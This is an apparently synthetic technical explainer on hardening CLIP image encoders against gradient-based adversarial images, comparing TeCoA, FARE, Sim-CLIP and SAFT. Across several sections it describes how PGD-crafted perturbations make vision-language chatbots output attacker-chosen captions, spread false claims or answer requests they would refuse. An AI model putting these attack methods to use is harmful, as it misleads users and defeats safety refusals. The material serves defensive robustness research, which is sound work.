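# Making CLIP-style encoders robust to gradient-based adversarial inputs with Siamese training and symmetric losses

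## What CLIP does, and how an altered image can mislead it

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. Training makes the lists similar when the text fits the image. Each list is called an embedding, or feature vector, and a network that produces one is called an encoder. Many later systems, including chatbots that answer questions about photographs, use CLIP's image encoder as their only source of information about an image.

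Someone who can compute how the encoder's output depends on each pixel can find a faint pattern that moves the vector a long way when added to a photograph, while the photograph looks the same to a person. The altered picture is called an adversarial image. It can lead to a wrong label, a caption that the attacker wrote, or a chatbot answering a request it would normally refuse.

One family of defences trains the encoder further until it gives an image and its attacked copy nearly the same vector. In the Siamese version, the image and its attacked copy pass through the same weights, and training reduces a symmetric loss, which moves each vector toward the other. Sim-CLIP and Sim-CLIP+ work this way. They and a later method, SLADE, build on an earlier one, FARE.

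### Two encoders and one space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. At each step, the encoders process a batch of N matched pairs, whose images and texts can be combined in N × N ways. N of these combinations are real pairs and the other N² − N are mismatches. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the mismatches. They used a batch size of 32,768, so each step includes 32,768 real pairs and more than a billion mismatches. The text that came with each image serves as its label, so nobody has to label the images.

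"Similarity" here means the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so doubling a vector doesn't change its cosine with any other vector.

Because images and texts share one space, CLIP can sort images into categories for which it had no specific training, a use that goes by the name of zero-shot classification. The user writes each category into a sentence such as "A photo of a cat.", encodes all the sentences, encodes the image, and takes the category with the highest cosine. With φ for the image encoder, ψ for the text encoder and t₁ to t_K for the sentences, the chosen label for an image x is

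$$\arg\max_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)).$$

The label is put in a full sentence because single words were rare as captions in the training data, and "crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine. Radford and colleagues found that the sentence template alone added 1.3 points of accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes. Their best model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures that CLIP did not use.

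This example uses invented numbers and vectors with three entries instead of several hundred. A photograph of a cat gets the vector (6, 3, 2), whose length is 7, and the text "A photo of a cat." gets (2, 1, 2), whose length is 3. Their cosine is (12 + 3 + 4) / (7 × 3) = 19/21, or about 0.90. An attacker then changes the pixels slightly, which moves the photograph's vector to (4, 5, 2).

| Label | Text vector | Cosine with the original image, (6, 3, 2) | Cosine with the altered image, (4, 5, 2) |
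|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1, 2) | **0.90** | 0.84 |
| dog | (1, 2, 2) | 0.76 | **0.89** |
| truck | (1, −2, 2) | 0.19 | −0.10 |

The answer changed from cat to dog because the image vector moved. The text vectors and the rule for choosing an answer did not change.

Real cosines between images and their captions are much lower than these. LAION-2B, a public set of two billion image-text pairs, includes only pairs with a CLIP cosine of at least 0.28, according to *OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023). Small differences still decide the outcome, because CLIP multiplies the cosines by a learned factor before turning them into probabilities. Radford and colleagues capped that factor at 100. At the cap, a label whose cosine is 0.02 higher than another's is about seven times as probable, so an attacker may not have to move the image's vector far to change the label.

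### One encoder behind many systems

A large vision-language model (LVLM) is a language model that receives image features from a vision encoder and answers in text. LLaVA is a simple and widely copied example. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from ViT-L/14, a CLIP encoder that cuts the image into small square patches and produces a vector for each. A matrix W maps each patch vector into the space that the language model, Vicuna, uses for words. Vicuna receives the results alongside the words of the user's question and writes the answer. Liu and colleagues first trained W alone, then W and Vicuna together, keeping CLIP's weights frozen throughout. The next version, LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), replaces the matrix with a small multi-layer network.

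OpenFlamingo, an open reconstruction of DeepMind's Flamingo, connects the parts differently. A module called a resampler takes in the patch vectors, and extra attention layers inside a frozen language model let the model use the resampler's output as it predicts each next word. Gao and colleagues released five models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and all contain the same frozen ViT-L/14.

Both systems use the patch vectors rather than the single summary vector that classification uses. A defence that stabilises the summary vector therefore helps a chatbot only if it also stabilises the patch vectors.

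Freezing the encoder saves a great deal of training, but when an image fools CLIP, the misleading encoding passes directly to the language model. Many systems are exposed to errors in CLIP. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) states that most large vision-language models use CLIP as their image encoder, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) adds that retrieval systems and image generators also use one or both of CLIP's encoders.

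Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), who introduced FARE in *Robust CLIP*, found direct evidence that images altered to mislead one system can also mislead another with the same encoder. They computed adversarial images against OpenFlamingo and showed them to LLaVA, which shares its encoder but has a different language model and different connecting parts. LLaVA's CIDEr score, which rewards overlap with captions that people wrote and can exceed 100, fell from 115.5 on unaltered images to 25.5. Images computed against LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. The unaltered scores come from the full test set and the attacked ones from a sample of 500 images, but sampling is unlikely to explain drops this large.

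### How much the attacker may change

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Research on these attacks limits the attacker by a perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed to any single value. For an original image x and an altered image z the condition is

$$\|z-x\|_\infty=\max_i |z_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon.$$

The symbol ℓ∞ (read "ell-infinity") names this way of measuring distance. Papers express the values on a scale from 0 to 1, so radii appear as fractions. A radius of 4/255 lets the attacker shift any red, green or blue value by up to four steps. There is no limit on how many values can change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, and the faint changes add up because the attacker can shift each value in whichever direction pushes the vector the desired way.

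Schlarmann and colleagues describe changes at a radius of 2/255 as completely imperceptible, but judge that a user who paid close attention could notice something at 4/255. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, call a radius of 16/255 large. It lets each value move by about 6% of its range, which tends to show as grain or mottling on smooth areas like sky or skin.

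A limit of 128/255 barely restricts the attacker. Every pixel value from 0 to 255 lies within 128 steps of mid-grey, so an attacker could replace any photograph with a plain grey rectangle and stay within the limit. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024), which introduced Sim-CLIP+, tests one attack at both 16/255 and 128/255 and lists it as imperceptible, which cannot be true in general at the larger limit.

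Work on classification often uses small perturbation radii. For example, *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) trains and tests at 1/255 and 2/255. A robustness figure means little without its radius, because an encoder that withstands attacks at 2/255 may fail at 8/255.

### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack has the least demanding aim, which is to cause any wrong output. Schlarmann and Hein tried this on the 9-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo. At a radius of 1/255, the model's CIDEr score on COCO, a standard captioning dataset, fell from 84.0 to 9.6. At 4/255 it fell to 1.7, below the score of about 3 that they got by shuffling correct captions among the wrong images. The wrong captions were far from correct. For example, the model captioned one picture "A herd of horses grazing in a field" before the attack and "A giraffe in an enclosure is attempting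 to drink from a bucket" after an attack at 1/255.

A targeted attack tries to make the model produce a specific text, and its success rate is the share of attempts that do so. Schlarmann and Hein got OpenFlamingo to produce the caption "Please reset your password" for 52% of images at a radius of 1/255 and for all of them at 4/255. A longer false statement about vaccine side effects was harder to produce, with success rates of 4% at the smaller radius and 84% at the larger. Targeted attacks also take far more computation than untargeted ones. In a trial on 100 images at 1/255, an untargeted attack halved the caption score after ten rounds of optimisation. The targeted attack had no successes after ten rounds, but succeeded 83% of the time after 5,000. A defence can therefore block most targeted attacks and still let captions degrade badly, and a targeted test with few rounds is weak evidence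 that a defence works.

The remaining aim is to get a harmful answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give, which is known as a jailbreak. The attacker pairs a forbidden request with an altered image meant to stop the model from refusing, and what the image shows hardly matters.

These aims also differ in whom they harm. Schlarmann and Hein were concerned with honest users: a third party posts an altered picture, someone asks a chatbot about it, and the chatbot passes on a fraudulent link or a false claim. This attack depends on the user not noticing the change, so the relevant radii are small. In a jailbreak, the user is usually the attacker and has no one in the conversation to hide the change from, so jailbreak studies allow much larger radii. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, makes a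 similar distinction. It classes evasion, the altering of inputs to cause errors, as a violation of a system's integrity and puts misuse in a separate class.

### What the attacker has

Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by the attacker's access and knowledge. For defended encoders, the most important distinction is which model's weights the attacker has. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the defended model's own weights, so they can compute exactly how its output responds to each pixel and adjust the image accordingly. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in many small steps and, after each one, brings it back within the allowed radius if it has moved outside. White-box access is a realistic assumption for any model whose weights are public, including CLIP, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo.

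In a transfer attack, an attacker without those weights runs the same computation on a substitute model and hopes that the image also works on the target. This works well when the two models share an encoder, as the exchange of images between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA showed. If the defender replaces the target's encoder with a hardened one, images made on the substitute are less likely to work.

Schlarmann and colleagues' figures for LLaVA with a FARE encoder show how much this matters. The model scores 102.4 on COCO with unaltered images. It scores 105.3 on images computed at 4/255 against LLaVA with the original CLIP, so that attack did no measurable damage. On images computed at the same radius against the defended model, it scores 40.9. Anyone who read only the second result would think the problem solved. The same caution applies to Sim-CLIP+. Hossain and Imteaj computed some of their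 jailbreak images on another chatbot, MiniGPT-4, and then tried them on LLaVA, so those results describe an attacker who did not use the defended encoder to compute the images.

### Keeping the vector still

Everything downstream of the encoder receives only the image's vector, so if an altered image gets almost the same vector as the original, whatever reads that vector should behave almost the same. Suppose a hardened encoder had moved the cat photograph's vector only to (6, 4, 2). Then "cat" would score 0.89 and "dog" 0.80, and the label would still be "cat". If the two image vectors are a distance d apart and the longer of them has length L, no text's cosine can change by more than 2d/L. Schlarmann and colleagues prove this bound for one image passing through the original and the fine-tuned encoder, and the same algebra covers two images passing through one encoder. There is no such bound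 for a language model, which can in principle react sharply to a small change in its input. It is still reasonable to expect similar behaviour, but experiments have to check it. The argument also gives no reason to expect protection when the attack is in the visible content of the picture, such as a harmful request typed into the image.

A steady encoder must still distinguish between different images, since one that gave every image the same vector would be useless. If a language model has learned to work with CLIP's original vectors, the new encoder must also give unaltered images roughly the same vectors as before. The main methods differ largely in how they meet these two demands.

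TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked ImageNet images so that each still matches the text for its correct class. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) credits it with starting the supervised line of work, which requires labels. FARE (2024) works without labels by pulling the vector of an attacked image toward the vector that the original, frozen CLIP gives the clean one. *Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) removes the frozen copy, passes both images through the encoder being trained, and compares their vectors by cosine similarity. Sim-CLIP+, from later that year, uses the same method to defend against jailbreak images. SLADE, which Hossain and Imteaj presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2025, compares images on both fine detail and overall meaning.

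TeCoA and FARE are still used as baselines, including in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026). *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that a short round of fine-tuning considerably reduces CLIP's accuracy on ordinary images, and instead trains a CLIP model on adversarial images from the start. This takes more computation because it repeats the pretraining that fine-tuning reuses.

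## Generating perturbed images during training

Training an encoder to treat an image and its attacked copy alike requires generating attacked copies throughout training, using the encoder's current weights. A fixed set made in advance would soon become less effective, because a perturbation that misleads the encoder at one stage may have little effect a thousand updates later.

### Training against the worst case

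Adversarial training combines two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|z_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L(\phi_\theta(z_i)).$$

Here θ is the encoder's weights, x₁ to xₙ are the training images, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the encoder's output gets worse. The inner maximisation searches within radius ε of xᵢ for the altered image zᵢ with the largest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss. The standard reference for this approach is a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues on image classifiers.

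In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the program keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss. Then it keeps the altered pixels fixed and updates the weights once to lower the loss before moving to the next batch.

No one can solve the inner maximization problem exactly for a network of this size, so training uses the best perturbed image found in a few steps. That image's loss may be well below the true maximum, and much of what follows depends on the size of this gap.

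### Two steps on one pixel value

The usual way to search is PGD, which despite the word "descent" in its name climbs when the aim is to raise a loss. Each step has the form

$$z^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{Proj}\left(z^{(t)}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_z L(\phi_\theta(z^{(t)}))\right)\right).$$

The gradient ∇L has one entry for every pixel value, and each entry measures how fast the loss would rise if that value increased. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, as +1, −1 or 0. The step size α sets how far each value moves, and Proj brings the values back into the allowed range.

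Suppose a red value starts at 100, the radius is 4/255, and the step size is 3/255. The value must then stay between 96 and 104.

| Step | Value before | Gradient | After adding the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | +0.80 | 103 | 103 |
| 2 | 103 | +0.01 | 106 | **104** |

The second gradient is eighty times smaller than the first, but the value still moves by the full three units before the projection cuts it back to the edge of the range. If the third gradient were negative, the value would drop to 101. Values must also stay valid colours, so one that starts at 254 can rise only to 255.

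Under this kind of limit, it is right to ignore the gradient's size and use only its sign. A small change δ raises the loss by about Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for value i. If no δᵢ may exceed α in size, the sum is largest when every value moves by the full α in the direction of its own gradient. This includes values with tiny gradients, because moving one value doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

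### What the attack maximises

PGD works with any loss that has a gradient, so the developer has to decide what counts as damage. TeCoA's attack maximises classification error. For an image with the correct label y, the loss is the cross-entropy

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k}e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}},$$

which grows as the image's vector turns away from the text for its own class and toward the texts for other classes. The attack needs a label for every image and a fixed list of classes, which for TeCoA is the ImageNet list. FARE's attack uses neither. It maximises the squared distance between the attacked image's vector and the one that the original CLIP gives the clean image:

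$$\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2^2.$$

These two aims can favour different images. The cat photograph in the earlier example has the vector (6, 3, 2). Suppose an attacker can move it to either (4, 5, 2) or (9, 4.5, 3). The first is 2.8 units away and changes the label to "dog". The second is 3.5 units away but points in the same direction as the original, so the label stays "cat". An attacker trying to change the label would choose the first, while one trying to maximise distance would choose the second. The second does no harm to a classifier, but a language model that reads the vector's entries directly would receive numbers 50% larger than it should.

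The choice of attack matters because the developer trains the encoder before knowing how people will use it. An attack on ImageNet labels finds weaknesses that matter for telling ImageNet classes apart but may miss others. An attack on embedding distance covers every direction in which the embedding can move, including some that no task depends on.

The wording of the text matters even among attacks that use labels. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* perturbed images from six animal classes to lower their cosine similarity with the single template "A photo of a {label}", and the similarity fell for every image. But only 64.8% of the perturbed images scored lower than their originals under CuPL, which replaces the template with descriptions written by a language model, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill". Only 28.6% scored lower under WCA, which compares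 the descriptions with small crops of the image. Some perturbed images matched the descriptions better than their originals did.

The 64.8% is the more informative figure because WCA changes the image as well as the text, and there is no particular reason to expect an attack computed on a whole image to work on its crops. Both figures count drops in similarity rather than wrong labels, and an image can become less similar to its class and still be classified correctly. Still, roughly a third of the attacks did not lower the similarity at all once the wording changed, so an encoder trained on such images may be learning to resist attacks on only one sentence.

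The researchers' remedy, SAFT, attacks several descriptions at once. A language model first answers the question "What does a {label} look like?" for each class. Because it may invent things (their example is a dog described as a winged mythical creature), they compare each description with the class name using CLIP's text encoder and keep the five closest. The attack then maximises

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\cos\left(\phi(z),\psi(t_y^{(m)})\right),$$

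where the t's are the M descriptions of the image's class. To succeed, the altered image has to move away from the descriptions on average, and a pattern that exploits the phrase "a photo of" gains little.

The SAFT paper fine-tuned a small CLIP encoder on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and tested it on 15 other datasets at a perturbation radius of 1/255. Against a 100-step PGD attack, SAFT averaged 35.4% accuracy, compared with 31.5% for TGA-ZSR, the best earlier method in the comparison. SAFT builds on TGA-ZSR's loss. Without the filter for invented descriptions, SAFT averaged 33.6%. Its lead over TGA-ZSR shrank from 3.9 points to 1.2 against AutoAttack, a tougher collection of attacks.

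Some of this gain may come from the outer problem rather than the attack. SAFT also uses the descriptions there, training the encoder to match attacked images to them, and richer text could help even if the attack were unchanged. SAFT also needs labels, so a developer with only unlabelled images can't use it.

### Why distance attacks need a random start

An attack on distance has a flaw at its natural starting point. When fine-tuning begins, the new encoder is an exact copy of the original. If the attack starts from the unaltered image, the two vectors are identical and their distance is zero. Zero is the smallest a distance can be, and at a minimum the slope is flat. The gradient makes this explicit:

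$$\nabla_z\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2^2=2\,J(z)^\top\left(\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\right),$$

where J(z) holds the derivatives of the encoder's outputs with respect to the pixels. The last bracket is zero, so the whole gradient is zero, and so is its sign. The image doesn't move. The next step starts from the same place and meets the same zero, so ten steps later the "attacked" image is still the original. The gradient for the weights contains the same bracket, so the loss gives the encoder nothing to learn from either.

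A random start adds a small random amount, within the radius, to every pixel value before the first step. This is needed because the slope of the squared distance from the original output is zero at the original image. For example, suppose an encoder takes one pixel value v and outputs 3v, and the original value is 100. The squared distance is (3v − 300)², with slope 18(v − 100). At 100 the slope is 0, so a gradient step would leave the value unchanged. At 101 the slope is +18 and at 99 it is −18, so after a small change in either direction, each later step moves the value further from 100.

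For FARE, the problem of a zero gradient at the unaltered image fades during training, because the encoder drifts away from the frozen original that supplies the target. On 500 ImageNet images, Schlarmann and colleagues found that after training at 4/255, the squared distance between the new and old vectors of an unaltered image averaged 47.6. At that distance, the gradient is no longer zero, so the attack can start from the unaltered image. They report the number of steps and the step size used in training but don't mention a random start. Since their encoder did become robust, something must have moved the images away from the point of zero gradient early on.

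If a Siamese method attacks its own similarity measure, the gradient at an unaltered image is zero throughout training. Both vectors come from the encoder being trained, so the cosine similarity between the image and itself is always at its maximum. Such a method therefore needs a random start, or a substitute for one, at every update.

An attack on labels normally avoids the problem of a zero gradient at the unaltered image, because its loss compares the image with texts rather than with another copy of the image.

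### The label in Sim-CLIP's attack formula

It is unclear which kind of attack Sim-CLIP uses. Hossain and Imteaj call the method unsupervised and write in their training settings that they discard ImageNet's class labels. But their formula for making the attacked copies contains a cross-entropy loss L(x, y), where y is the image's true label. Taken literally, the two statements conflict, because that loss cannot be computed without the label.

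The Sim-CLIP+ paper has the same conflict, since Hossain and Imteaj again call the method unsupervised but define the attack with the true label and cross-entropy. They write only that methods such as PGD produce the attacked copies, without naming the loss, on the Sim-CLIP project page, which lists the work for the 2026 International Joint Conference on Neural Networks.

The formula may be right, in which case the attack would need class texts as well as labels, much as TeCoA's does, and only the outer loss would be unsupervised. Alternatively, the formula may be a textbook definition of PGD copied into the paper, while the actual attack targeted the cosine similarity between the two copies. The method would then work without labels, but it would need a random start throughout, which neither paper describes. The labels may also have been CLIP's own predictions, which would fit the word "unsupervised"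 but not the phrase "true label".

Anyone reproducing Sim-CLIP has to pick one of these, and the choice could change the result. Hossain and Imteaj attribute Sim-CLIP's advantage over FARE to its cosine loss and Siamese design, but some of that advantage could come from the attacked images if the two methods trained on different kinds.

### How far and how many steps

FARE and Sim-CLIP each come in two versions, trained at radii of 2/255 and 4/255. A larger radius lets the attack find more damaging images, and making the encoder robust to them changes more of its original behaviour. Schlarmann and colleagues' results for a smaller CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, show this trade-off over a wider range of radii. All the fine-tuned encoders in this table used FARE with ten attack steps, and the figures are average accuracies on 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

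| Training radius | Unaltered images | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | **64.1%** | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 60.5% | 20.1% | 2.9% |
| 4/255 | 48.6% | **33.7%** | **21.9%** |

Training at 1/255 lowered performance on ordinary images by less than four points but gave almost no protection against perturbations of 4/255. Training at 4/255 lowered performance on ordinary images by more than fifteen points. The larger ViT-L/14 that chatbots use was trained at 2/255 and 4/255. Training it at 2/255 kept performance close to the original CLIP's and still gave some robustness at 4/255, but only the encoders trained at 4/255 fully resisted targeted attacks on chatbots.

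The same trade-off appears in the vectors. An attack at 4/255 moved the original CLIP's vectors by an average squared distance of 903.8. FARE encoders' attacked vectors were 103.9 from the original clean ones after training at 2/255, and 81.9 after training at 4/255. On unaltered images, the smaller training radius gave the smaller distance, 32.7 against 47.6.

The number and size of the steps together limit how far a pixel value can move. FARE uses ten steps of 1/255. At a radius of 4/255, the allowed range for a pixel value is 8/255 wide, so ten steps are enough to move a value from one end to the other. Two steps of the same size from the unaltered image could move it by only 2/255, so an encoder nominally trained at 4/255 would have been trained only on changes up to half that size. Sim-CLIP also uses ten steps, but Hossain and Imteaj don't give their size.

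Schlarmann and colleagues chose ten attack steps for FARE partly because they thought that more steps per image might have to make up for its shorter training. Earlier work had found two or three steps sufficient for ImageNet classifiers trained for 300 passes over the data, while FARE makes only two passes. They didn't test other step counts for FARE, but they did compare the original TeCoA encoder, trained with two attack steps and ten passes, with their own TeCoA encoder, trained with ten steps and two passes. Both were trained at 1/255, with a total of twenty attack steps per training image.

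The version trained with more steps reached 53.2% accuracy on ImageNet under attack at 1/255, compared with 35.8% for the two-step version. On the other datasets, both scored 38.2%. Other training settings also differed, so the ImageNet gain may not come from the extra steps. The tie elsewhere suggests that two steps can be enough at such a small radius, since a single step of 1/255 already reaches its edge.

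Two steps may be too few for distance attacks, even at a radius of 1/255. When the Melbourne researchers trained with two-step PGD at that radius, FARE scored 17.9% under attack and TeCoA scored 26.0%. In Schlarmann and colleagues' ten-step runs at the same radius, FARE scored 38.0% and TeCoA 38.2%. FARE's attack starts where the loss is flat, which could explain why shortening the attack hurts FARE more. If the first step only moves the image off the flat region, just one step is left to increase the loss. This is a guess, because the two groups also used different training images and test sets. However, FARE also had the best accuracy on unaltered images in the Melbourne comparison, 58.7%, and a weak training attack would produce that combination of good ordinary accuracy and poor robustness.

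At the extreme, the attack finds no harmful perturbations and the encoder trains on ordinary pictures. The Melbourne researchers included that case as a baseline, and its accuracy under attack averaged 6.6%. An attack that finds some perturbations but is too weak to find others can be harder to notice. The training loss falls as the encoder learns to resist the perturbations in its training images, but those the attack missed remain as harmful as before. The loss can also fall because the encoder's gradients stop pointing toward the damaging changes, which makes them harder for that attack to find. Because the training loss is computed on images from the same weak attack, the developer can't use it to tell these cases apart and has to test the finished encoder with a stronger attack.

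## Choosing the loss that keeps clean and perturbed features close

The outer loss determines what the encoder learns from the perturbed images. TeCoA, FARE and Sim-CLIP all train the encoder to bring the vector of a perturbed image closer to a target, but they differ in the target and in how they measure closeness. FARE and Sim-CLIP differ in both, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference matters.

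### Matching the text of the right class

Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. For an image x of class y and class sentences t₁ to t_K, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}}(\phi,x,y)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}}.$$

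Training lowers the same cross-entropy that the attack raises. The text encoder ψ is frozen, so the K text vectors do not change. The formula does not include the original CLIP's vector for the image.

Schlarmann and colleagues write the formula with unscaled cosines, as above. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so with 1,000 classes the correct class could never get a probability above about 0.7%. Working code presumably multiplies the cosines by CLIP's learned scaling factor first.

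Because the sum covers only the training classes, the loss can fall while the encoder gets worse at tasks that include other classes. Suppose the training classes were just "cat" and "truck", and an update moved the cat photograph's vector from (6, 3, 2) to (4, 5, 2). Its cosine with "cat" would fall from 0.90 to 0.84, but its cosine with "truck" would fall further, from 0.19 to −0.10, so the loss would go down. If a user later added "dog" to the list, the photograph's cosine with "dog" would be 0.89, higher than its cosine with "cat", and it would be labeled a dog.

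In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests on unaltered images, TeCoA training at 2/255 raised accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2% but lowered accuracy on a dataset of car models from 77.9% to 50.1%. FARE lowered accuracy on the car dataset only to 70.5%.

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, add that TeCoA pulls every image of a class toward one sentence, such as "a photo of a dog", although the images differ. Their method, AdvFLYP, instead trains on a million images from the web with their captions. It uses CLIP's original contrastive loss, so each attacked image has to match its own caption better than the other captions in the batch. At a radius of 1/255, AdvFLYP averaged 34.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on 14 datasets, compared with 32.2% for TeCoA. On unaltered images, the averages were 54.3% and 51.4%. AdvFLYP changes the training images as well as the loss.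 When the researchers used the contrastive loss on ImageNet images captioned by a language model, robustness still improved over existing methods, but by less than with the web images.

### Matching the original encoder

FARE's target is the frozen original CLIP's vector for the unaltered image:

$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2^2.$$

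Each training image therefore has its own reference point, which stays fixed throughout training. The loss covers both robustness and clean performance because the maximum over images z includes the unaltered image x. The clean vector therefore can't be further from its original position than the worst attacked vector is. If the loss for an image is 1, its clean vector and all its attacked vectors lie within distance 1 of the original, and thus within distance 2 of one another. These bounds are guaranteed only for the true maximum, which PGD approximates.

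The distance is computed on the class token's output, a single vector per image, and not on the patch vectors that LLaVA reads from the encoder's second-last layer. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including all the vectors in the loss, but this took more memory and computation and brought no improvement, so they kept only the class token. Its stability evidently carries over to the patches to a useful degree, though the loss doesn't require it. SLADE adds an explicit comparison of patches.

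*Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) goes further to keep clean features fixed by freezing the entire encoder and training only a small projection head on top. One of the losses it explores trains the head's output for an attacked input to match the clean output from an earlier training stage. The frozen encoder keeps everything it learned, but the head has to correct a vector that the attack has already corrupted.

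### Matching the encoder's own clean output

Sim-CLIP passes the clean image x and the attacked image z through the encoder being trained. Write R_c = φ(x) for the clean output and R_p = φ(z) for the perturbed one. The basic quantity is the negative cosine similarity,

$$D(R_p,R_c)=-\frac{R_p}{\|R_p\|_2}\cdot\frac{R_c}{\|R_c\|_2},$$

and the loss averages it over both directions:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimCLIP}}=\tfrac12 D(R_p,\mathrm{sg}(R_c))+\tfrac12 D(R_c,\mathrm{sg}(R_p)).$$

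The marker sg, for stop-gradient, means that the program treats that output as a constant. Hossain and Imteaj include it to prevent collapse. Both halves of the loss always have the same value because the order of two vectors doesn't affect their cosine. The lowest possible loss is −1, when the two vectors point the same way.

A stop-gradient holds the clean image's vector constant only during a single update. Each update changes the weights and therefore the vector, so the target moves throughout training, and no loss term ties it to the original CLIP.

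As an extreme example, if training led the encoder to swap the first two entries of every image vector, all cosines between image vectors would stay the same, and so would the Sim-CLIP loss. But the cat photograph would now have the vector (3, 6, 2), whose cosine is 0.76 with "cat" and 0.90 with "dog". The encoder would be as robust as before but would classify the cat as a dog, because the text vectors would not have changed. FARE's loss for the clean photograph alone would rise from 0 to 18.

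| Method | Target for the attacked image's vector | Measure | Fixed throughout training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Text vector of the correct class | Cross-entropy over cosines | The class texts' vectors |
| FARE | Original encoder's vector for the clean image | Squared ℓ2 distance | One vector per training image |
| Sim-CLIP | Current encoder's vector for the clean image | Negative cosine | Nothing |

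### How distance limits the change in cosine

FARE minimises a distance between image vectors, while zero-shot classification uses cosines between images and texts. Theorem 3.1 in Schlarmann and colleagues' paper, the source of the 2d/L bound mentioned earlier, connects them. For any image x and any text t, with φ_FT for the fine-tuned encoder,

$$|\cos(\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x),\psi(t))|\le\min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2},\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x)\|_2}\right)\|\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2.$$

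The proof rescales every vector to length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is their dot product. The change in cosine is then the dot product of the text vector with the difference between the two image vectors. A dot product with a unit vector can't exceed the other vector's length, so the change is at most the distance between the two rescaled image vectors.

We still need to bound that distance in terms of d, the distance before rescaling. Dividing both image vectors by L, the length of the fine-tuned one, leaves them d/L apart. The fine-tuned vector now has length 1, but the original one may not. Two vectors that are d apart differ in length by at most d, so rescaling the original vector to length 1 moves it by at most another d/L. The total distance is therefore at most 2d/L. Dividing by the original vector's length instead gives a similar bound, and the theorem uses the smaller of the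 two.

If both vectors have length 10 and fine-tuning shifted the image's vector by 0.5, no cosine can change by more than 2 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.1. A caption whose cosine with the image was 0.30 will therefore stay between 0.20 and 0.40. This bound is conservative, since the largest possible change is actually about 0.05. A single shift can't both turn the vector as far as possible and change its length as much as possible.

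The theorem applies to every text, including texts not used in training, and TeCoA's loss has no comparable guarantee. But the shifts in real FARE encoders are too large for the bound to guarantee that labels stay the same. After training at 4/255, the average squared distance is 47.6, which corresponds to a shift of about 6.9. A change in cosine of 0.02 can be enough to decide a label. The vectors would have to be about 690 units long to guarantee a smaller change than that. With vectors of length 10, the bound would be 1.4, which rules out very little. The theorem explains why lowering the loss should help, but the evidence that FARE preserves CLIP's abilities comes from its test scores.

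### What a cosine leaves out

A small distance guarantees similar cosines, but the reverse is false. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1 and are 5 units apart. A cosine loss is at its minimum for this pair, while FARE's squared-distance loss is 25.

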